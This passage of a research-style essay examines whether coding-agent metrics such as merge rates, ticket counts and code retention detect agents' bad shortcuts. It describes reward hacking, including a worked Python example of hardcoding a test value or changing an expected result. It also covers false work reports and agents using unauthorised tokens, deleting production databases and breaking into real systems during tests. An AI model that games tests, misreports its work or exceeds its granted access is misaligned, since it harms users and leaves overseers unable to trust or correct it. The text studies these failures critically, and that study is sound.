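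OpenAI's September report did find something like this shift, with notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring runs. But researchers were also handing over more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower success rates. Grouping tasks by estimated length partly corrects for these changes in the mix of tasks, though two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Success rates doubled in one group and nearly tripled in the other while new models were coming out, so better agents probably explain much of the increase.

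A classifier can also count a task as a success despite flaws that matter to the researcher. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". For example, an agent might succeed in getting an experiment to run but write code that is hard for the next person to read.

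Anthropic publishes the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which may miss the same errors that the Claude models doing the work miss. Claude's 26% and the OpenAI agents' 46% measure different things, so they can't show which company's agents are better.

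Comparisons with test-based scores have the same difficulty. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data from OpenAI and Google with projections from benchmarks, using the *task horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, Naam puts the benchmark-based horizon for the leading models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the estimate for OpenAI's real tasks (about 12 minutes).

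Naam concludes that the benchmark charts greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. The gap is too large to dismiss, and it fits the pattern in METR's experiment, where agents scored higher when their work was judged by tests than by maintainers. But Naam's calculation changes both the tasks and the judge. A benchmark designer removes tasks that nobody could complete from the instructions given, while a researcher may give an agent an idea that was never going to work. Impossible tasks, one of the objections Naam discusses, matter most at an 80% threshold, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach it.

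### When the user says nothing

The person who asked for the work is in some ways the best judge of whether it is done. If she writes "perfect, that's fixed it", she is satisfied, at least for now. If she writes "it still rejects the 29th", the agent has more to do. But people often end a session without writing either. They may have got what they wanted, given up and fixed the bug by hand, or only been asking a question. A product that counts silence as success will count all three cases as completed tasks.

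Vendors can look for a later event instead, such as a pull request, but then they have to choose what to divide by. In figures Cursor published for its cloud agents in June 2026, one-turn conversations had a higher merge rate per pull request than long conversations, but a lower one per conversation. About a third of one-turn conversations opened a pull request, and 67% of those merged. Among conversations with twelve or more turns, more than four in five opened one, and 59% of those merged.

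If each conversation opened at most one pull request, multiplying the two rates gives the share of conversations that ended in a merge. For one-turn conversations, this is a third of 67%, or about 22%. For long ones, it is at least about 47% (80% of 59%).

| | One turn | Twelve or more turns |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that open a pull request | About 33% | More than 80% |
| Pull requests that merge | 67% | 59% |
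| Conversations that end in a merge | About 22% | At least 47% |
| Merges per 100 turns | About 22 | At most 5 |

Long conversations have the lower merge rate, but they end in merged work more than twice as often. They fall behind again in the last row, which relates merges to the number of turns. Even if every long conversation opened a pull request, 100 of them would produce 59 merges from at least 1,200 turns. A company that cares about its developers' time might reasonably prefer merges per turn to the other two measures.

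Cursor presents these data under the heading "A few more turns go a long way", which suggests that developers would get more merged work by continuing. That may be true, but developers also choose which conversations to continue. Someone who only wants an explanation of the date function can get it in one turn, without a pull request. If half of the one-turn conversations were like that, 44% of the rest would have ended in a merge, and nearly all of the long conversations' advantage would disappear.

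### Closing the ticket

An issue tracker, such as Atlassian's Jira, can record completion much later, after review, merging and release. It does so when a person or an automatic rule changes the status of an issue, or *ticket*. Jira also groups issues into *epics*, which cover whole projects or features.

Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms measures software output by resolved Jira issues and epics. An issue counts as resolved in their data once its code is running in the live product, so resolution requires more than a merge. The records run from January 2021 to March 2026 and cover about 700,000 workers. The study compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, which works only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the time a firm spends on security and legal approval, for example, has little to do with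 how fast it is growing.

| Change after adoption | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12%, not significant | 30% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5%, not significant | 23% |
| Jira issues and epics resolved | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Agents may still have raised output, since an increase of 10% would be compatible with the data. But a firm that took its 30% increase in code as a 30% increase in finished work would have greatly overestimated the gain.

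Tickets have no fixed size, so if agents encouraged teams to write larger ones, the number resolved could stay level while output grew. Chen and Stratton checked for this by using machine learning to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each ticket. The average predicted time did not change after adoption, so larger tickets probably don't explain the result.

Teams might also write more tickets when they work with agents. At Atlassian, a team of five built a product with agents and compared it with a similar product colleagues had built traditionally. The team wrote nearly five times as many tickets per person, and its output per engineer was also about five times as high, by measures such as net lines of code and the size of the database structure. Code per ticket was therefore about the same, so ticket counts would have reflected the gain. This is one company's account of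 one project, built with tools it sells, but it gives some reason to think that a fivefold improvement at ordinary firms would have been visible in Jira.

A ticket can be marked as resolved even if the work was done badly or not at all. A team may close a ticket because it has decided not to do the work, or because another ticket covers the same bug. It may also set the tracker to close tickets automatically when a pull request merges, in which case closing the ticket involves no judgement beyond the decision to merge. As with merges, a mistake and its repair can count as two completed tasks.

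Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measure software releases instead of tickets and also find that the gains shrink between writing code and releasing it. *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, reports their estimates for autonomous agents as 240% more commits, 80% more projects and 30% more releases, based on data from over 500,000 GitHub developers. These effects are larger than those Chen and Stratton found in the 718 firms, perhaps partly because their averages include everyone in a firm that adopts a tool, even people who never use it.

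Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the steps that still depend on people. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort of 0.25, where zero would mean extra AI effort could not make up for missing human effort. They also found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces had risen moderately, but total app use had not.

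## Do these signals register bad shortcuts in the code itself?

Many projects require automated tests to pass before a change is merged, and a task often counts as done when its tests pass. But an agent can make a failing test pass without fixing the program, and several ways of doing so are visible in the diff.

### One failing test, three ways to pass it

Suppose the theatre charges a 5% booking fee, rounded to the nearest penny, with half a penny rounding up. On a £12.50 ticket, 5% is 62.5p, so the fee should be 63p. The program works in whole pence and has a test for this price:

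```python
def booking_fee(price):
    return price * 5 // 100

def test_booking_fee():
    assert booking_fee(1250) == 63
```

The `//` sign divides and drops the remainder, so the function returns 62 and the test fails. The honest fix adds half a penny before dividing, which gives the right fee for every price:

```python
    return (price * 5 + 50) // 100
```

An agent could instead write code that fits only the price in the test:

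```python
    if price == 1250:
        return 63
    return price * 5 // 100
```

Or it could leave the function alone and change the fee that the test expects:

```python
    assert booking_fee(1250) == 62
```

All three changes turn the test green, but after either shortcut the theatre still charges 49p instead of 50p on a £9.90 ticket.

The agent could also delete the test, or add a line that makes the test program skip it. Or it could hide an error. If the payment code raises an error to stop a booking whenever the fee on the receipt differs from the fee on the card, the agent could catch that error and ignore it, and bookings would go through with the wrong amount.

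Copying code in violation of its licence is a different kind of shortcut, because the copied code may work correctly. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes software containing the code to publish their own source code on the same terms. If the agent reproduces a rounding function from such a project and leaves out the licence notice, the diff shows the function but not where it came from.

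Even a careful reader can't always tell a shortcut from a fix by the diff alone. If the theatre had decided to round its fees down, changing 63 to 62 would be correct, and the diff would be the same.

Here is what happens to the code if the developer accepts the agent's edit and leaves it alone for an hour:

| Change | Lines in the diff | Tests | Accepted lines still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest penny | 1 replaced | Pass | 1 of 1 |
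| Special case for £12.50 | 2 added | Pass | 2 of 2 |
| Change the expected fee | 1 replaced | Pass | 1 of 1 |
| Skip the test | 1 added | Pass, with one skipped | 1 of 1 |
| Delete the test | 2 removed | Pass, with one fewer | None to track |

In every row, the acceptance rate includes one suggested edit and one accepted edit. If the developer merges the change, it counts as one merged pull request, and a tool that relies on the tests marks one task as completed. The figures would be the same if the agent hid the payment error or copied the licensed function. A dashboard that counts accepted lines would show twice as many for the special case as for the proper fix.

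The shortcuts also score better than an honest failure. If the agent can't work out the rounding and says so, the test keeps failing, the task counts as unfinished, and a project that requires passing tests won't merge the change. If the agent suppresses the failure instead, the test no longer blocks completion or merging.

### How often agents cheat on benchmarks

Researchers call this behaviour *reward hacking*. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, defines this as earning a reward on a task without demonstrating the capability the task measures. Its two examples are editing the tests that grade the work and fetching a published solution.

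The company reports the share of all attempts that passed a benchmark and then scored zero for reward hacking. Attempts that cheated but still failed don't count toward that share. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, an AI judge reads the full session record of every passing attempt and flags both edited test files and solutions copied from the internet, so the rate combines weakened tests with other kinds of cheating. On FrontierCode-AA 2.0, the checks look only for access to the published solution, so the rate doesn't measure weakened tests.

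Cursor has published a comparison with the same limitation. Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum setting, passed 91% of a set of benchmark tasks under standard conditions and 82% under stricter ones. Cursor attributes the inflated score of its own model, Composer 2.5, to access to known fixes, and a fix that an agent looked up can still be good code.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, distinguishes between the behaviours. The team used software to review a Qwen model's session records from training tasks built from real pull requests. The last column below follows from the two before it.

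| Behaviour | Share of all runs | Pass rate | Share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Tampering with the tests' checks | 3.7% | 47.3% | 2.9% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% | 5.7% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | 25.8% |

Runs with these behaviours passed less often than average, probably because agents tamper most when they are stuck and because the Qwen team had already closed some of the easier loopholes. Even so, about a quarter of the passing runs involved fitting code to the visible tests. These rates are for one model in training, and the reviewing software flagged behaviour that *could* produce an undeserved pass, so they are not rates for finished products.

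A more recent experiment, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (November 2026), found little outright tampering by four coding agents over 504 steps of programming work. The agents edited test files in 445 of the steps, as expected when the tasks asked for new tests, and removed 101 lines containing checks, but none added a marker to skip a test. The study also looked for cases like the theatre's altered test, where the agent's version passed while the project's original tests failed, and found none.

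The agents were less reliable when they described their work. The study confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had completed. In one, OpenCode reported that its single test passed, but its code failed all three of the researchers' hidden tests.

### What agents do to tests in real projects

Benchmark tasks are often harder than everyday work and have a grader that the agent can try to beat, so the rates may not apply to ordinary pull requests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed signs of an agent with 95,759 that did not. All came from 391 Java repositories and were merged between January 2025 and April 2026.

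Within the same repository, and for changes of the same size, the pull requests with agents were more likely than the human ones to add tests and less likely to modify or delete them. Their odds of deleting a test were 0.51 to 0.77 times the human odds, depending on the kind of change. So agents don't seem to make a habit of deleting tests, the crudest shortcut, at least in merged Java code.

Test deletion is also a poor measure of cheating, because removing a test is often correct. Milanese and colleagues cite an older study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

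A more direct measure in the study is how often a modified test lost every explicit check that could make it fail. This happened to 458 of the tests modified in pull requests with agents (0.79%) and 1,658 of those modified in human ones (0.49%). The raw rate is higher for agents, but the losses are concentrated in a few projects, and a statistical model estimates that in a typical repository agents do this much less often than humans. Milanese and colleagues draw no conclusion in either direction, which seems right.

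Their measure would miss the theatre's altered test, because changing 63 to 62 leaves a check in place. It could also wrongly flag a harmless refactor that moves the checks into a shared function. The study included only merged pull requests, so it can't show how many weakened tests reviewers rejected.

An agent can also write a weak test in the first place. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 changes to test files in AIDev's agent pull requests and found weak checks, or none, in 80.2% of them. That figure overstates the problem because the classification used only the lines an agent had added, so a small edit to a well-tested file could count as weak. Tests that only check whether something is true also counted as weak. In newly created test files, where the whole file is visible, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for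 Claude Code.

Milanese and colleagues examined complete test functions and found no explicit check in 6.4% of the tests that agents' pull requests added, compared with 10.6% of the tests in human pull requests. People may put their checks in shared functions more often, which would explain some of the difference. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that agents write empty tests more often than people do.

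A test can have many checks and still be useless, so counting checks can overrate it. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark, evaluates agents' tests by running them on deliberately broken code. In one task, the researchers replaced the body of a function that handles incoming email with an instruction to return zero. GPT-5.4's test used a mailbox whose messages the program had already processed, where zero is the right answer, so all three of its checks passed on the broken version.

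Agents also use *mocks* more often. These are stand-ins that return a fixed answer in place of another part of the program. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that, among commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of those by other authors. Mocks are useful for tasks such as testing the theatre's checkout without charging a real card. But a test that replaces `booking_fee` itself with a mock that returns 63 will pass whatever the real function does.

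Agents often have no failing test to get around, because no existing test covers the code they changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) studied 4,882 agent pull requests in AIDev and found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines. Passing tests on those pull requests provide very little information about the change, even if the agent was honest.

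Projects don't seem to favour pull requests that come with tests. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that the share of agent pull requests touching a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Merge rates for closed pull requests were much the same with or without tests (85% with and 86% without for Codex), except for Devin, whose rate was 44% with tests and 61% without. The study counted only test files that an agent added or modified, so a pull request that only deleted a test file would be in the group without tests.

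### Do reviewers notice?

Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers notice a weakened test in an agent's pull request. A researcher could make a first attempt by comparing how often merged and rejected pull requests in the AIDev dataset removed checks from tests. For now we have to rely on evidence about related questions.

Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written pull requests than with human-written ones. In the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, practitioners gave inspecting the tests a higher priority when the pull request was AI-written. 43.9% said they would block approval of an AI-written change if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

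Reviewers can act on these intentions only if they look at the change, and Duma and colleagues found visible human involvement in only a small minority of agent pull requests. They counted even remarks as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review comments.

Experiments suggest that reviewers miss many problems in code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to decide whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the code as human-written or AI-written made no clear difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, 94% of developers failed to detect sabotage by an AI agent during a task of about five hours, though planted sabotage differs from a weakened test.

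People can recognise reward hacking when they are asked to look for it and have enough information. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers independently judged whether generated session records contained a reward hack, and of what type, and their agreement was high. But they could see the agent's steps and knew what they were looking for, while a reviewer usually has a diff and a description that the agent wrote.

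### How much a merge tells us

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much evidence a signal gives about whether an agent took a bad shortcut. For a merge, it is the probability of a merge when the agent took one, divided by the probability when it didn't. If the ratio is 1, a merge is no evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly a merge suggests that the agent didn't take a bad shortcut.

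Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of an agent's pull requests contain a weakened test, and that reviewers merge 60% of those and 70% of the rest. The likelihood ratio of a merge, with a weakened test versus without one, is 0.60 / 0.70, or about 0.86. Out of 1,000 pull requests, 30 contain a weakened test. Reviewers merge 18 of those and 679 of the other 970, so 18 of the 697 merged pull requests contain a weakened test. That is about 2.6%, compared with 3% of all pull requests.

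So review has lowered the share of pull requests with a weakened test from 3% to 2.6%. Reviewers rejected 12 of the 30 bad pull requests, but they also rejected 291 clean ones for other reasons. To get the share down to 0.5%, they could merge only about 11% of the bad ones.

The merge rate is no better as a warning. If the share of the agent's pull requests that weaken tests rose from 3% to 9%, the merge rate in this example would fall only from 69.7% to 69.1%, and most teams would put that down to chance.

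The merge rate can even be higher for the worse agent. A second agent might do the same work but leave the test failing in those 30 difficult cases and report the failures. If the project merges none of the 30, this agent's merge rate is 67.9%, almost two percentage points below that of the agent that weakened the tests.

Real likelihood ratios are available for a related fault, a pull-request description that doesn't match the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 closed agent pull requests on whether the description fitted the size of the change, the types of file and the kind of task. They flagged 406 (1.7%) as badly mismatched. In a wider set of mismatches that they sorted by hand, the most common type (45.4%) was a description claiming changes the agent had not made.

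| Agent | Flagged pull requests | Merge rate, flagged | Merge rate, others | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% | 0.06 |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% | 0.72 |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% | 0.92 |
| All five | 406 | 28.3% | 80.0% | 0.35 |

Devin and Claude Code had only 13 flagged pull requests between them, too few for a useful ratio of their own. Copilot accounts for most of the overall drop in the share of mismatched descriptions, from 1.7% of all pull requests to 0.6% of merged ones. Without Copilot's pull requests, a merge looks less informative, with a ratio of about 0.75, not far from the invented 0.86.

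Copilot's flagged pull requests were probably easy to reject. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these pull requests were placeholders. A reviewer can spot an empty diff in seconds, but has to know something about the theatre's rounding rule to notice that 63 has become 62.

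The scoring method is also rough. When Gong and colleagues checked it against their own judgements of 600 pull requests, about a quarter of those it flagged were not clear mismatches, and it missed nearly half of the real ones. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match their code, slightly better than people's do.

A ratio of raw merge rates can even point the wrong way. In Banik and colleagues' data, projects merged 72.6% of pull requests whose tests had only weak checks and 59.7% of those whose tests combined several strong ones. The resulting ratio of 1.22 makes a merge look like evidence of worse testing. But the pull requests with strong checks were larger and came from more popular projects. After Banik and colleagues adjusted for such differences, pull requests with strong checks had 1.28 times the odds of being merged, so reviewers do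 seem to prefer better tests somewhat.

### What later checks catch, and what they change

Defenders of these counts can reply that a shortcut stays in the code, where hidden tests, a second reviewer, a revert or a bug report may later expose it. This is a good reason to think that fewer shortcuts reach users than the merge figures alone suggest. Whether the original count then changes depends on which check finds the shortcut.

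*Hidden tests*, which the agent can neither read nor edit, catch a shortcut only if they include an input that exposes it. A test for the £9.90 ticket would expose both of the theatre's shortcuts, because both still give a fee of 49p, but a test for a £20 ticket would expose neither, because 5% of £20 is exactly £1 and needs no rounding.

They also can't detect test tampering by an agent that still writes correct code. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts such tampering as reward hacking because its rules forbade agents from changing the tests' checks, whatever the outcome. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to make cheating easy, compared hidden tests with an AI judge and with a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

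Few companies keep hidden tests for everyday work, but most could run the project's old tests on the agent's new code, much as *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* did. This would expose a deleted or altered test if the fault is still there. It would miss a special case written to pass the old test, and it would raise false alarms whenever the team had meant to change the program's behaviour.

A second reviewer can catch any shortcut that she reads and understands. If she rejects the pull request, the merge rate falls. If she instead asks the agent to restore the test and fix the rounding, and it does, review has worked well, but the merged pull request counts the same as if the agent had never taken the shortcut.

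After a merge, neither a revert nor a repair lowers the merge count, because each is a new pull request.

| Later check | Effect on the original count |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests, before scoring | The task counts as failed |
| Second reviewer refuses the change | One fewer merge |
| Second reviewer gets it corrected | None on merges |
| Revert | None on merges; retention falls if accepted lines disappear within the tracking period |
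| Bug report and repair | None on merges; retention falls only if the repair removes accepted lines in time |

Retention is the only one of these measures that can fall when a developer discovers a bad shortcut late, but it is usually tracked for only a short period. It also works badly for deleted tests, because restoring a test adds lines without removing any that the agent wrote, which leaves the agent's retention rate unchanged.

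People only report bugs they notice. The theatre's faulty fee is a penny too low, and few customers will complain about that. Qi and colleagues had to rerun merged performance fixes to find their unannounced changes in behaviour.

Companies could count repairs, but linking them to the original change is hard. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-labelled pull request. They were also more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, by nearly the same amount, so they may just have been busier.

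It is even harder to connect a deleted test to the damage it causes. Suppose the agent fixes the rounding properly but also deletes the test to save trouble. The following year, a developer raises the fee to 6% and accidentally drops the rounding. The old test would have caught the mistake, but now it goes live. The bug report will point to the developer's change, and the agent's pull request will still count as a success.

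## Do these signals register what the agent did outside the code?

If the agent tries out its leap-day fix on real birth dates from the theatre's live database, as in the example near the start, the diff contains no trace of this, though it would show a deleted test.

An agent can act in other objectionable ways and still produce an equally clean diff. It can use a password that nobody gave it, send private data to an outside service, delete files or databases outside the repository, or access systems unrelated to the task. It can also falsely tell the user that it ran checks.

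### Why a merge is such weak evidence here

A reviewer normally sees the diff, the test results and the agent's description. If these are the same for two sessions, she is equally likely to merge the pull request from either one. The likelihood ratio of a merge is then exactly 1, so the merge is no evidence of what else the agent did in the session. Acceptance and retention have the same limitation, because a developer who accepts and keeps an edit is judging the edit.

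In data from many tasks, the ratio could still be below 1. Agents may be more likely to use somebody else's password when a task is hard, and hard tasks are less likely to end in a merge. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, with merge rates of 80% and 50%, and the agent misuses a password in 1% of the easy tasks and 5% of the hard ones. Projects would then merge 55.0% of the pull requests that involved a misused password and 65.3% of the others, a ratio of 0.84. But the ratio is 1 within each group of tasks. The overall difference in merge rates reflects how hard the tasks were, since reviewers did not catch any of the misuse.

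The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose an agent needs to see a customer's record but has no access to it. The agent should stop and ask, which leaves the task unfinished for now, whereas an agent that uses a colleague's password without permission can finish the same day. Quick completion of such a task is therefore a reason to be slightly more suspicious.

### What would expose each route

If an agent uses a colleague's password to look up the failed sign-ups, the diff looks the same as it would otherwise. The password appears there only if the agent writes it into the code, where automated scanners may find it. The database may log the access, but under the colleague's name, so no one may ask questions until she notices a sign-in at three in the morning. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*,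 describes similar behavior during trials inside the company. It mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", which are strings of characters that grant access much as passwords do.

Reading private data changes nothing, so no test or bill will differ afterwards. Sending the data creates a copy, and the recipient or the people it concerns may complain. *Claude Code*, a third-party guide to Anthropic's agent, reports that an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview posted code on a public page against the user's wishes. Anyone could have read the page, but a reviewer would have had no reason to look for it.

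Deletion is the most likely of these routes to be noticed, because something often stops working. If the booking site goes down before the merge, the team may well hold the change back, and the ratio falls below 1. But some deletions do no visible harm for a long time. If the agent frees up disk space by deleting last year's backups, the theatre won't find out until it needs them.

When an agent acts on systems outside the task, other people usually have the evidence. If it rents extra servers to speed up its tests and leaves them running, the bill arrives weeks after the merge. If it writes to a supplier, the supplier may call to ask what the message meant. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 describes rare instances of the model sending unauthorised emails to complete its tasks.

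A false report differs because the reviewer reads it. If the agent writes that it tried the sign-up form with 29 February and it worked, she is, if anything, more likely to approve, so the ratio can rise above 1. Many projects rerun their tests automatically, which would expose a false claim that the tests passed, but few people repeat a check that the agent claims to have done by hand. Reviewers could at least compare the mismatched descriptions that Gong and colleagues studied with the diff, whereas nothing in the pull request would contradict a false claim to have tried the form. If the fix works, nobody may ever find out that the agent didn't try it.

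### Two databases deleted in real use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs on a user's instructions. He had told the agent to observe a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody changes anything, but it deleted his live production database. SFist (2025) reproduces Lemkin's post of 18 July and the reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

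During a freeze, there should have been no finished tasks to count. Deleting records from a database adds no lines of code and opens no pull request, so it would not have changed the acceptance or merge figures. The public evidence came from the chat, in screenshots Lemkin posted of the agent calling its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment".

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data with a rollback, but according to Fortune (2025), he then recovered it himself. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, adds that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. The entry is the weaker source on both points because its summary is AI-generated and it describes the data loss as permanent, which doesn't fit Fortune's account. Masad's response was mostly about access. Replit began automatically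 separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane describes how PocketOS, the small company he founded to make software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in *staging*, a practice copy of the system, when it found a mismatch in login details. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, using a Railway token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume in nine seconds.

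None of this changed PocketOS's code, so if the agent had gone on to finish the staging job, the diff would not have shown the deletion. The outage made the deletion obvious. Crane was complaining publicly to Railway within ten minutes, and the next morning customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. PocketOS first went back to a three-month-old backup but eventually recovered its data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*.

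The Verge also advises caution about the details, because some of them come from the agent. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It wrote this afterward, in reply to an upset user, so the explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The command that deleted the volume, which Crane also published, is much better evidence.

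If the agent's guess had been right, it would still have used a token that nobody offered it and deleted a volume without asking. But only test data would have been lost, no rental firm would have called, and the job would probably have counted as a success. PocketOS found out what the agent had done because of the damage, but the same behavior elsewhere may cause no damage.

### A test that reached real companies

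*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents, each with a different Claude model, in which the model gained access to real organisations' systems during a test. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

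Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside machines, probably all belonging to security companies that inspect new packages, installed it. The model used one company's leaked credentials to get into that company's live database.

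A score based on retrieving the flag would not depend on whose machines the model had searched. Mythos 5 ran out of time while preparing another package, so the results would presumably have listed the exercise as unsolved.

Anthropic found the conduct in session records, which it calls transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR, which is now investigating the incidents independently. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, so the company's files had contained a step-by-step account of a real break-in for about seven months.

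Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for break-ins. But the evidence would be just as hard to find in a coding session that left an equally detailed record and that nobody had reason to open.

### Reports that don't match the work

False reports are easier to study, because users argue with agents about them and some of those arguments are public. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) classified 339 claims from real sessions in which a user challenged the agent's report and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside genuine edits and tests. Only 21 misstated the outcome of a check, and 13 misstated what the agent had done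 or when.

In one session, the user wanted changes added to an open pull request. The agent merged them on its side, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, and the user became suspicious because the pull request still showed conflicts. In another session, the agent reported that a fix was live and the production service healthy. The service was healthy but still running the old version. In a third case, an agent cut a code checker's output down to the line confirming that the checker had run, then reported "All clean". Later validation found a formatting error.

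The agents had done real work in all of these sessions, and they would have received credit for it under a count of commits or passing tests. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, fixing the problem took a median of three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent activity. A false report is therefore usually quick to fix once somebody challenges it. If nobody does, the user may build on a change that never arrived.

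Collecting only cases where a user challenged the agent misses the false reports that users believed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which supplied the data Yang and colleagues started from, has the same limit. Tang, Chen and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and left out problems the developer silently fixed by hand. Violations of an explicit instruction appeared in 49% of complaints about command-line agents and 32% of complaints about agents inside an editor. The complaints about command-line agents also involved damage to the wider project and to outside systems. These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents do these things.

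### Which records hold the route

The session record is the most complete source. For the leap-day fix, it would include the query that copied the birth dates and show whether the agent opened the sign-up form it claimed to have tried.

Yang and colleagues tested how well a model can check reports against these records. Their detector, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, breaks a report into claims and compares each with what the agent had done up to that point, looking for the kinds of error they had catalogued. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in 409 reports, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. The difference suggests that a reviewer needs to know what to look for as well as having the evidence. These scores measure agreement with the researchers'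 own reading of the records.

Records sometimes don't establish the state of the work. Yang and colleagues left 56 of 395 disputed claims unclassified for this reason.

If a product asks permission before running a risky command, the log can include both the request and a person's decision made before the action, which most records lack. But many developers in the survey described earlier often approved at least one kind of request without looking closely, so a logged approval may reflect very little thought. The command itself may also show little about the risk. The command that wiped PocketOS's data identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, with no indication that the volume was in production.

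A company can also have an agent's activity data sent to the company's own monitoring systems as *telemetry*, a stream of automatic measurements. Anthropic directs customers who want each user's token counts and estimated costs to export them from Claude Code through OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard. A sudden jump in cost might lead someone to an agent that had been running all night, but it wouldn't explain what the agent was doing. To find that out, someone would have to collect and review telemetry with an entry for each command.

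Databases, hosting companies and email providers keep *access logs* of which accounts connected and when. These logs don't depend on the coding tool, but they identify only the account, so an agent that uses a colleague's password will appear as the colleague. Many systems also don't log reads by default, so they would not have recorded the agent that copied the birth dates, which only had to read them.

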